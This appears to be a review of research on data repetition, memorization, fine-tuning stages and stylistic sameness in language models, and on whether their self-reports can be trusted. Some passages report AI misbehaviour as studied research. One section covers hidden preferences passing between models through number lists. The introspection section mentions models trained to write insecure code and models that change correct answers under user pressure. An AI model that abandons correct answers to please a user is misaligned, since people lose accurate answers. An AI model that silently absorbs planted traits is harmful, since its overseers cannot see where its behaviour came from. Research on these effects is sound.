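Borec and colleagues also tested whether random sampling would reduce copying. For documents that appeared 20 times in the training data, a top-p setting of 0.8 reduced the smaller model's copying from 69% to 37%. For documents that appeared 30 times, copying fell only from 99% to 93%, because the memorized token had nearly all the probability at each step and sampling rarely chose another.

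### How repetition damages the rest of the model

Repeating some documents can make a model worse at predicting all other text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) ran an early controlled study of this effect, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. In one run, an 800-million-parameter model took 90% of its training tokens from text that appeared once and 10% from a small set that appeared 100 times. It predicted new text about as well as a model half its size. Repeating a larger set a few times, or a tiny set thousands of times, did less damage.

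Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage from repetition peaks when the repeated set is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. They found that repetition most harmed a model's ability to reuse text from its prompt. When 3% of training tokens were repeated, at the worst number of repetitions, some models repeated a paragraph from the prompt only as well as models a third of their size, while their general predictions suffered far less. A model with this weakness might rely more on remembered names than on those in the prompt. That would matter for default style, but the study didn't test open-ended writing.

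Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, returned to the question with training budgets that grow with model size, as is now usual. They trained six sizes of model, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. In every run with repetition, 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents, and only the number of repetitions changed. If T is the total number of training tokens and each repeated document appears R times, the repeated documents contain

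D = 0.1 · T / R

different tokens. A higher R therefore means a smaller set, not more repeated text.

The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repetitions of a set of 50,000 tokens, and the largest with about 155 repetitions of 4.5 million tokens. Across all the settings, the highest loss was only 1% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. But loss falls slowly as training grows, so even a small increase can cancel out a lot of computation. To measure this, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to six runs without repetition,

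L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 · C^(−0.317)

where C is the amount of computation. They then solved it for the C that would give the same loss as each run with repetition. At its worst setting, the largest model did no better than an unrepeated run with about 67% of the computation. If the repeated tokens had merely taught the model nothing, it would still have had the benefit of the other 90%, so the repetition must have done harm as well as wasting computation.

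The 67% figure is approximate, because Chudnovsky and colleagues trained only one model at each setting and fitted three parameters to six data points. They consider the peak at an intermediate number of repetitions more reliable.

Chudnovsky and colleagues also found that the worst number of repetitions is roughly inversely proportional to model size. Their formula would put it at about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters, close to the seven repetitions that Olmo 3's developers describe for the best web pages. The similarity may mean little, because Chudnovsky and colleagues derived the formula from models at most a twentieth of that size and warn against using it for exact predictions about very large models. They also chose which pages to repeat at random, whereas Olmo 3's developers chose by quality.

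*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) tested a different case, in which the entire collection is repeated evenly. Models with 146 million parameters, trained on only 100 million unique tokens, reached their lowest loss after 59 passes, with or without deduplication. That experiment compared another pass with stopping training, whereas the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues compared it with training on new text.

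### A regression model of the damage

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a linear regression, without any language data. Each example has a list of numerical features, and its label is a weighted sum of all of them. The model is fitted using only some of the features, so it wrongly attributes part of the hidden features' effect to the visible ones. These errors tend to cancel out over many different examples, but they add up over copies of one example because the copies all have the same hidden features.

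Suppose that some examples appear once and others appear r times each. The expected error on new examples is

H · [1 + tr(B⁻¹ (U + r²V) B⁻¹)], with B = U + rV

where H is the size of the hidden features' effect. U and V are matrices that record how much information the single and repeated examples give about the visible features, with each repeated example counted once. The trace, tr, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Repeated examples have r times their normal weight in the fit, B, but r² times their normal weight in the errors.

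A simplified calculation shows how this produces a peak. It uses 50 visible features, 900 examples that appear once and 100 places for repeated examples, with the assumption that the repeated examples share no visible features. The table gives the part of the error due to the learner's wrong weights, as a percentage of H.

| What fills the 100 places | Error from wrong weights |
|---|---|
| 100 new examples | 5.0% |
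| Nothing | 5.6% |
| 20 examples, 5 times each | 6.6% |
| 5 examples, 20 times each | 7.9% |
| 1 example, 100 times | 6.9% |

With five examples repeated 20 times each, the learner distorts its weights to fit all five. With one example repeated 100 times, the learner distorts its weights more strongly but in only one way, so it can memorize that example while the other 900 still determine nearly everything else.

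In regression simulations by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the most harmful repeated set was larger for learners that saw more features, just as it was for larger language models. The simulations show that harm can peak at a particular set size without anything specific to language models. They present the regression as an analogy, since it doesn't show that the same process causes the peak in language models.

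### Duplicated pictures and the imitation threshold

Duplicates in the training data lead image generators to copy too, but captions also matter. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli and colleagues report that copying was common in generators trained with captions and often absent in those trained without them. Duplicates of a picture led to less copying when their captions differed than when they were the same. This fits the idea that a generator learns what goes with a particular context, so a caption that always comes with one picture can lead the generator to reproduce that picture.

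In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma and colleagues (2024) studied when image generators recognizably imitate an artist's style or a person's face without copying any one picture. They compared how many pictures by each artist or of each person the training data contained with how well existing generators imitated them, and looked for the number at which imitation suddenly improved. They estimated this imitation threshold at 200 to 600 pictures, depending on the generator and on whether it was imitating a style or a face.

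The estimate doesn't come from training generators with controlled numbers of pictures, so other differences between artists could affect it. For example, an artist with many pictures online may also have a more recognizable style. In addition, the threshold is for styles that the prompt asks for. A generator might need far more pictures of starry skies before it painted them unasked, or fewer if the alternatives were rare.

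### Between copying and style

Most of these experiments measure copying or loss, neither of which measures default style. Loss on new text is averaged over so many subjects that a new stylistic habit in the model's fiction might barely change it.

The closest evidence concerns what Borec and colleagues call "soft" memorization, in which the output resembles a training text without matching it word for word. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) measured this resemblance by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn a model's 64-token continuation into the original. Fewer changes were needed when a passage appeared more often in the training data, so repetition increased soft memorization as well as exact copying. Simple passages needed fewer repetitions, but "simple" here means that a compression program can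 shorten the passage, as with a list of numbers. The result therefore doesn't show that models pick up clichés more easily.

Duan and colleagues give the example of a website's disclaimer that, by their count, appeared only once in the part of training they examined. In the model's version, readers are told to check product claims with "the manufacturer or provider", but the original's mention of any other "party in question" is missing, and different text follows. Duan and colleagues treat this as recall of a single example, but the wording sounds like a stock notice that other sites may use with small changes. They counted a passage as repeated only if at least 30 tokens matched in a row, so they could have missed such variants. If the model learned the notice from many variants, the example is closer to a learned style than to a memory of one page.

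Xu and colleagues provide clearer evidence that repetition can change a model without producing copies. In another version of their experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with text from randomly chosen books. After 128 appearances, the 8-billion-parameter model's continuations overlapped with the originals no more than unrelated text does. But its perplexity on the originals was 3.6, compared with 82 for excerpts that had appeared once. The model had learned a great deal about these passages that a search for copied text would have missed. Nobody has tested whether that learning also affects the model's new stories.

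The results also show that a measure of variety can be misleading. In the main experiment, the share of distinct words in the 8-billion-parameter model's continuations rose from 0.245 for excerpts that had appeared once to 0.538 for those that had appeared 128 times. The books themselves scored about 0.54. The score rose because the model was copying varied human prose, which made its output less original.

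An experiment on style would have to separate the effect of repeating one story from the effect of including different stories that share a feature. Researchers could train one model on a set with 100 copies of a single lighthouse story, another on a set with 100 differently worded lighthouse stories, and a third on a set with only one lighthouse story. The three sets would be the same size and otherwise as similar as possible. The researchers would then ask each model for thousands of stories, using prompts that don't mention the sea. After removing near-copies of training stories, they would count how many of the remaining stories included a lighthouse.

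If training on the 100 copies made lighthouses common in otherwise new stories, repetition alone would have created a default. If only the 100 different stories had this effect, the variety of the examples would matter more than how often the model saw each one. The researchers would also need to vary the number of copies, since the effect might appear only above a certain number or weaken beyond one. They would need to add the copies during pretraining in some runs and during fine-tuning in others. Experiments that repeat a chosen metaphor in fine-tuning data already cover part of this design.

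## Experiments on fine-tuning data and comparisons of training stages

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) added chosen metaphors to a small fine-tuning set to learn whether post-training creates a model's defaults or brings out ones the base model already has. Better examples should remove a default that fine-tuning created, but changing a few examples may do little if the default comes from pretraining.

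They started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 950 general examples from LIMA, a small collection of instructions and answers. LIMA contains no requests for metaphors, so they added 30 examples written by Claude, all in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used the images that models usually produce for those topics. The examples taught the model the form of a metaphor without suggesting its content.

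The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors for each test topic. It favored one image for each of four topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. No metaphor in the fine-tuning set compared anything to a river, so the model almost certainly learned to connect time with rivers during pretraining.

This is good evidence about where the images came from, but weaker evidence about why they were so dominant. When Fortier and colleagues changed the form of the 30 examples to "Like [image], [topic] is", the model used similar images less consistently. The form of the examples therefore seems to affect how narrow the output is, even when it doesn't change which image is most common.

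### Rivers and sandwiches

Fortier and colleagues next did four separate training runs, each adding one metaphor for each test topic with the exact prompt they would later use in the test. One run used the most common image from the first experiment, one the second most common and one the sixth. The fourth used food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon".

Adding one metaphor that used the most common image raised that image's share of the outputs to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12%, even when an example of it was added, and the food images never appeared.

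The food result is far from frequency matching. The training set's only answer to "Write a metaphor about time" was about a sandwich, so a model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would have written about a sandwich every time. The model was trained on that answer 14 times, once in each pass over the data, but never used the image in 100 attempts.

Most of these runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Fortier and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters. The table shows how often the leading image appeared in those runs.

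| Topic | Leading image | 30 general metaphors only | One leading-image metaphor added | One food metaphor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia | photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt | shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language | map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope | seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a default but not introduce one. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, in which an example multiplies the odds of any image by a similar factor, but the images start from very different probabilities. One river metaphor raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, multiplying its odds by about 7. If "sandwich" started at 1 in 100,000, the same multiplication would raise it to only 7 in 100,000, and it would almost never appear in 100 samples.

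The model did start comparing time to a sandwich when the training set contained five to seven copies of the metaphor, which supports this explanation. If each copy multiplied the odds by 7, six copies would raise an image's probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 50%. The close match means little, because the starting probability is invented and training corrects a model more strongly for answers it considered unlikely. But the calculation shows that a single copy could fail even if the model had no special resistance to new images.

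The claim that fine-tuning can't introduce a default therefore holds only for very small amounts of data. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that their fine-tuning data doesn't contain. This is a fair point about metaphors, but it doesn't apply to every default, since Olmo 3's post-training data contains thousands of stories with names such as Elias or settings such as lighthouses.

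It is also unclear whether the number of copies or their share of the data matters more. Five to seven copies made up about 0.5% to 0.7% of this training set. The same share of the 2.3 million examples used for Olmo 3 Think would be roughly 12,000 to 16,000 copies.

Full fine-tuning with the food metaphors did reduce the river's share from 57% to 39% and the photograph's from 79% to 32%, although the model never used the food images themselves. The average across the five topics fell from 43% to 26%, compared with a smaller drop from 39% to 32% in the LoRA runs. Another training run might give somewhat different figures, but the drop for nostalgia is too large to be explained by chance in sampling 100 outputs. This result counts against Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that more varied fine-tuning data might not directly reduce sameness, because a single unusual example seems to have weakened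 a stock image.

### Base models that answer like assistants

If the images come from pretraining, a base model should produce them without fine-tuning. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Fortier and colleagues gave three of them unfinished texts to continue. The plain version was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The assistant version added "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words.

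With the plain version, Llama's outputs compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. With the assistant version, 87% of its outputs compared time to a river. The table gives each base model's most common image for the assistant version.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
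| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Part of the difference between the two versions comes from how the images were measured. Continuations of the plain version often didn't follow the "[topic] is a [image]" form, and the program that extracted images sometimes failed to find one. This would make that version's images look more varied than they were. But embedding similarity, which doesn't depend on extracting an image, was also highest for the assistant version in all three models.

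These results show that a base model can be very repetitive before any post-training, but they don't show that the repetition comes from human writing. Recent pretraining collections include text written by chatbots, and Olmo 3's developers deliberately added assistant-style text before finishing the base model. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." may lead the model to imitate those passages. If so, the base model could have learned the river or the thief from older assistants, and part of the cause would be another developer's post-training. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge than the other two.

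Another experiment started the text with three complete metaphors. When the examples used common images (a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm), 82% of the generated metaphors about time used a river and 17% a thief. With less conventional images (a library, a garden and a kettle), 27% used a river, 2% a thief, and the rest 26 other images. Examples from nature led to more metaphors using mist, seeds and fog.

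A model that matches its training data should behave in this way. On the web, a list of clichés probably continues with another cliché, and a list of unusual comparisons with another unusual one. The base model therefore has a different distribution of metaphors for time in each context, some narrow and some wide, rather than a single distribution that post-training either preserves or changes. Fine-tuning can make the model usually draw on a narrow one when it answers a plain request, and in that sense it can create a default from metaphors that all came from pretraining.

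The favorite metaphors also change between stages. Llama's base model with the assistant opening and the version fine-tuned on 30 general metaphors have the same favorites for time and doubt, but the favorite changed from a bridge to a map for language, from a time machine to a photograph for nostalgia, and from a light to a compass for hope. Olmo 3's favorite for time may also have changed. Its base model chose a thief in 85% of its answers, but the paper's sample answers from the three post-trained versions of the same size all use a river. These are only three answers to a differently worded prompt, but they would be surprising if post-training had only revealed the base model's favorite.

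Fortier and colleagues report a preliminary analysis in which frequency in the pretraining data alone couldn't predict which images would dominate. They studied only metaphors, on five topics. All of their fine-tuning experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and about a thousand examples, far fewer than commercial assistants learn from. They changed individual examples but didn't test the effect of changing the style of the whole fine-tuning set.

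### Three ways to train Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 models allow a comparison on that larger scale because their developers made several assistants from one base model. Karouzos and colleagues tracked variety across 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters. These were the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models, which were trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning (RL), without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimization (DPO).

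The tests covered 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, code and questions about values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6, and the main measure was the average embedding distance between the answers. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Model line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
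| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at the SFT stage to the composition of the data. Two models wrote the SFT answers for Think, while Instruct was trained on data from a wider range of sources. The researchers advise developers who want varied output to use several teacher models.

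Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, so the comparison is less direct than the table makes it look. If the base model's variety is 100, Think's SFT reduced it to 38, and Instruct's SFT then raised it to 62. Instruct's −38% is therefore the net result of training on narrow data and then on broader data. It doesn't show how much variety a base model would lose if trained directly on the broader data, which might be much less than 38% or perhaps more.

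The increase from 38 to 62 shows SFT making a model's output more varied. Karouzos and colleagues caution that it may partly be an effect of retraining any narrow model. The two sets of examples also differed in that Think's included long written-out reasoning, while Instruct's left it out and included calls to software tools.

The averages over 15 tasks also obscure how little difference the broader data made for stories. Base-model stories had an average distance of 0.540, which fell after SFT to 0.240 for Think and 0.276 for Instruct. The gap between the two models was much larger for news summaries and for questions designed to catch common misconceptions. On two tasks, Instruct's answers were less varied than Think's at this stage.

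The two lines ended at nearly the same level, with final distances of 0.199 and 0.202 for stories. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determines when a model loses variety but not how much it ends up keeping. Two lines are too few to establish this, especially since they share a base model, a round of SFT, a pool of DPO prompts and an RL method, any of which could explain why they ended at similar levels.

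Making Think answer immediately, without reasoning first, didn't restore its variety, although its stories became slightly more varied (0.245, compared with 0.199). It also lowered the model's accuracy on high-school geometry problems by 32 percentage points. The narrowness therefore came mostly from what the model had learned rather than from the act of reasoning, but training on written-out reasoning may still have produced it.

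RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that RL is harmless to style, because the rewards were mainly for skills such as mathematics, code and following instructions. Karouzos and colleagues found no sign of a reward for creative writing. The stories stayed as varied as the base model's but got no better, since an automatic judge preferred them to base-model stories about half the time. Models kept less variety overall when the reward depended on code passing its tests (88%) than when it depended on following instructions (99%). A reward for a certain tone, such as the one OpenAI blames for its models' goblins, could affect stories much more.

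### SFT or DPO?

Fortier and colleagues also compared training stages, using the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested two sizes of Olmo 3 Instruct and two of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. The table shows the average embedding similarity between 50 answers to the same query.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
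| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They describe the later increases as modest and conclude that sameness is already established after SFT. For Tülu 3, this understates the effect of DPO. In the smaller Tülu model, the distance between answers (1 minus their similarity) fell by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198. It fell by about as much in the larger one. In the Olmo models, DPO reduced the distance by 13% to 15%.

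The Tülu scores after SFT may not be especially high either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. If the two studies' scores are comparable, the Tülu models' answers after SFT were hardly more alike than those answers, and clear repetition began with DPO.

Later training made answers more alike overall, but the same queries tended to get the most repetitive answers at every stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between one stage and the next. This part of the study included no base models, so it can't measure how much similarity SFT added.

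On Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO reduced the distance for stories from 0.276 to 0.225. This 18% drop is close to the 15% that Fortier and colleagues found for open-ended queries to the same-sized model. Karouzos and colleagues' average for Instruct fell by more than a third at that stage, from 62% to 39% of the base model's variety, but this average includes summaries and code problems, where DPO had its largest effects.

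SFT accounted for 88% of Think's total loss of variety in stories and 78% of Instruct's, before any training on preference pairs. Typicality bias in Olmo's own preference data therefore can't explain most of the loss, at least by this measure. Typicality bias could still have shaped the older models that wrote the SFT answers. The bias in Olmo's data could also have strengthened particular habits without changing the embeddings much, since a story about Elara and the same story about Elias probably have very similar embeddings.

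### Wrong answers and failed stories

Losing some kinds of variety does not harm the user. Suppose a base model tries an arithmetic problem 16 times, giving the right answer eight times and a different wrong answer each of the other eight times. After training, it gives the right answer all 16 times. Its answers are now more alike, even if it can still use every correct method it could use before.

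Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured the variety of all 16 answers, then of only the correct ones. If variety falls just as much among the correct answers, the model's range of answers has narrowed, but if the fall mostly disappears, training mainly removed mistakes.

The share of the fall in variety that remained among correct answers depended on the task. It was about 83% for following format instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 38% for one set of programming problems. For another set, HumanEval, it was under 10%, so nearly all the lost variety had come from code that didn't work.

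Stories can't be divided into right and wrong in this way, but a base model can still fail to write one. It may wander off the subject or continue with something that isn't a story, and such failures will count as variety when measured with an embedding model. Thennal D K and Hatzel left the same base model out of their study because its stories were incoherent. The automatic judge rated the finished Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the fall from 0.540 to about 0.200 therefore probably comes from fewer failed attempts, though the study doesn't show how much.

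### When fine-tuning makes output more varied

Skobelev and colleagues argue that SFT has no built-in tendency to make output narrower. They compare a model with the people or texts it is supposed to imitate, using the probability that two independent answers are the same. If this is C(q) for the model and C(p) for the target, the collision ratio is

R = C(q) / C(p)

A ratio of 1 means the model repeats itself exactly as often as the target does. A higher ratio means the model is too repetitive, and a lower one means it is too varied, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

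They show that the average ratio over many training runs is

E[R] = 1 + (V + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

where V is the variation in the learned probabilities from one run to another and b is the average error in those probabilities. V and ‖b‖² can't be negative, so they can only make the model more repetitive. The last term, 2 p·b, can be positive or negative. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's most common answers.

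Suppose half the target stories are set at sea and half on land, so that C(p) is 0.5. If half the training runs produce a model with 70% sea stories and the other half a model with 70% land stories, the errors cancel on average. But two stories from the same model share a setting with probability 0.58, so R is 1.16, and random error alone has made the models too repetitive.

Suppose that 90% of the target stories are set at sea, and a model that started with equal shares has reached only 70%. Two target stories share a setting with probability 0.82, and two of the model's stories do with probability 0.58, so R is about 0.71. The model's stories are too varied because it hasn't finished learning to set them at sea as often as the target does.

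Skobelev and colleagues found both kinds of error when they trained 20,000 small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities. They then fine-tuned four existing assistants, two Gemma and two Qwen, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question, so they could compare the model's probabilities with real answers from at least 60 people in that group.

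Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were too repetitive, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a ratio close to 1. A small amount of fine-tuning made this model worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey.

In a test with computer programs, before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied in structure than people's accepted solutions, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level. The measure counts only programs that follow Python's grammar, whether or not they solve the problem, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

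A collision ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model gives the right answers in the right proportions. If 60% of lighthouse keepers in the target are called Thomas and 10% Elias, a model that swaps those two shares has the same ratio as one that matches the target exactly.

These results and the 62% loss at Think's SFT stage can both be true because they use different baselines. Skobelev and colleagues compare each model with its fine-tuning data, while Karouzos and colleagues compare each model with its base model. If Think's two teachers gave much the same answers, a model could match them perfectly, with a ratio of 1, and still lose most of the base model's variety. Sampling the two teachers repeatedly on the same prompts would show how much of the loss came from them.

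The survey results are also an unusually favorable case, because many people answer the same question and the fine-tuning data therefore contains a range of answers to it. A typical SFT set has one answer for each prompt, and a request for a story has far more possible answers than a survey question. The experiments don't show how many human-written stories a model would need to learn a human range of plots.

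### A preference passed on through numbers

Karouzos and colleagues' advice about teachers assumes that a model learns its habits from the content of the teachers' answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a habit could also pass through data unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment to find out when the effect occurs.

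A teacher model gets a system prompt saying, for instance, that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer containing anything other than numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and then ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" In some cases the student names the animal from the teacher's prompt much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

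This could be a serious problem for searches like Hamilton and Mimno's, which look for a model's favorite words in its training data. If a preference can pass through lists of numbers, the data may have contributed to a model's preference for a word even if the word never appears there.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, which changes a matrix of the model's parameters from W₀ to

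W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here B and A are small matrices that training adjusts, α controls the size of the change, and r is the rank, which limits how complex the change can be. When the teacher model favored wolves, the student named wolves 1% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. The best rank differed by animal, and there was no effect for dolphins. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

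The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that reached 50.4% was trained and tested with the same standard prompt, which introduced it as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues removed that prompt for the test, the rate fell to 12.9%. Switching off the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt nearly eliminated the effect.

The paper's title may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't say what method the service uses. For open models, subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for widespread defaults, because a habit such as using the name Elara appears with many different prompts, and the name is plainly visible in Olmo 3's training stories.

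Training on lists of numbers made a student model favor wolves, while training on a sandwich metaphor did not make a model mention sandwiches. Differences between the experiments may explain the contrasting results. The student was trained on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that strongly favored wolves, rather than on a single example, and wolves were already a fairly common answer. Fortier and colleagues also used Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning.

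### Which disagreements are real

The claim that pretraining supplies the defaults is compatible with the claim that fine-tuning data determines how much variety survives. Fortier and colleagues mostly measured which image a model chose, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how far apart its answers were. A base model could supply both the river and the rubber band images, and SFT could then make the river far more common in answers to a plain request.

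Researchers disagree more about whether broader fine-tuning data would solve the problem. Skobelev and colleagues show that enough data from the right people brings a model's variety to the human level. Karouzos and colleagues expect more teachers to reduce the loss of variety during SFT but doubt that this would change the model's final variety. Fortier and colleagues think sameness may follow from the general objectives of language-model training, which would make it hard to fix after pretraining.

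This last view goes beyond the evidence. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, and it didn't prevent the base model that wrote about rivers from learning a wide range of images. That model used at least 26 other images when its prompt contained less common metaphors.

Karouzos and colleagues' doubt is harder to dismiss, because Instruct regained variety during SFT but then lost slightly more than it had gained during DPO and RL. Skobelev and colleagues stopped after SFT, so their results don't show whether a model that reached the human level of variety would stay there through the later stages. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the Olmo 3 base model on many different human answers to each open-ended prompt, without first training it as Think, and then applying the usual DPO and RL.

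## What models say about their own preferences, and how far it can be trusted

Asking a model about its stylistic defaults is much quicker than sampling thousands of stories or retraining it. A user could ask how often it names characters Elias, whether it prefers that name, and why it uses it. The answers are all self-reports, but they make different claims, so each needs its own check.

A claim about frequency, such as "I name the hero Elias in one story out of ten", is the easiest to check, because anyone can sample stories and count. To test a claim about preference, a researcher could ask the model whether it likes writing about lighthouses, then offer it pairs of story ideas in separate conversations and count how often it picks the one with a lighthouse. Each pair should appear in both orders, since a model may favor whichever option comes first. Consistent choices would show whether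 the model's statements match its behavior, but not what it writes by default. A model could choose a windmill over a lighthouse in every pair and still write mostly about lighthouses when the prompt leaves the setting open.

Confirming a model's explanation of its own preference, such as "I use Elias because the name is common in my training data", requires training records. The model can't consult these from memory, because training changes its parameters without storing a list of documents or a count of how often each name appeared.

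The model can still offer an explanation, because its training data contains a lot of public writing about AI, probably including articles that blame chatbots' habits on biased data or human raters. It may repeat one of these explanations whether or not the explanation fits how it was trained. OpenAI's account of the goblins, by contrast, came from searching training outputs, not from a self-report.

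Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a language model's account of how it produced a piece of "creative" writing is not a valid example of introspection, meaning a report that draws on the model's own internal states. A model that claims to have crossed out a weak first line, for instance, may only be repeating what poets say about their work. Comșa and Shanahan do accept a more modest example, in which a model correctly infers its own temperature setting.

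### Predicting one's own answers

An outsider who read enough of a model's output might also be able to guess its temperature. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a stricter test, in which a model must predict its own behavior better than another model trained on the same examples.

Binder and colleagues asked models simple questions about their own behavior, such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of correct predictions and tested them on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

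After this training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, reached only 31.8% when trained to predict Llama's behavior. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's behavior correctly only 36.6% of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers from Claude, which changed its behavior. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior then matched its new behavior more often than its old behavior (35.4% versus 21.7%), although the new training included no predictions.

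Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then extract the second character. This would explain why the method failed for longer outputs. When asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

That result is weaker evidence about stylistic defaults than it seems. If a model named every hero Elias, someone who always guessed Elias would be right every time, and self-knowledge could not improve on that. The failure shows that models couldn't predict which stories would depart from their usual choice, but they might still have been able to say what that choice was.

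Another model can also predict some of a model's habits about as well as the model itself can. Llama learned to predict whether it would give in to pressure from a user, for example by changing its answer when asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted this behavior in Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

### Preferences assigned at random

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied broad tendencies instead of single answers. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as taking risks or writing insecure code, without describing that behavior in the training data. The models could still describe it. For example, a model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

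After fine-tuning on unsafe code, a model may generate statements about producing dangerous code. These statements could reflect self-knowledge, but *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests a simpler explanation. The pretraining data may already have associated unsafe code with such statements, so fine-tuning on the code could have made the statements more likely too.

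A random preference avoids most of this difficulty, because nothing in earlier text could have paired it with a suitable description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom had to make one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character always chose the option with the higher score

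U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the normalized value of an attribute and each w is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. A negative weight on ceiling height means that Macbeth prefers low ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never included the weights behind those choices. The researchers then estimated each model's actual weights from a new set of its choices, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute.

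Common sense would predict the direction of a randomly drawn weight correctly only about half the time. For example, a model that relied on it would say that Macbeth wants plenty of space and high ceilings, but the draw is as likely to make him dislike space as like it. Over 500 weights, such guesses should have almost no correlation with the assigned values. Using separate conversations also prevented the model from looking back at its choices and working out the weights from them.

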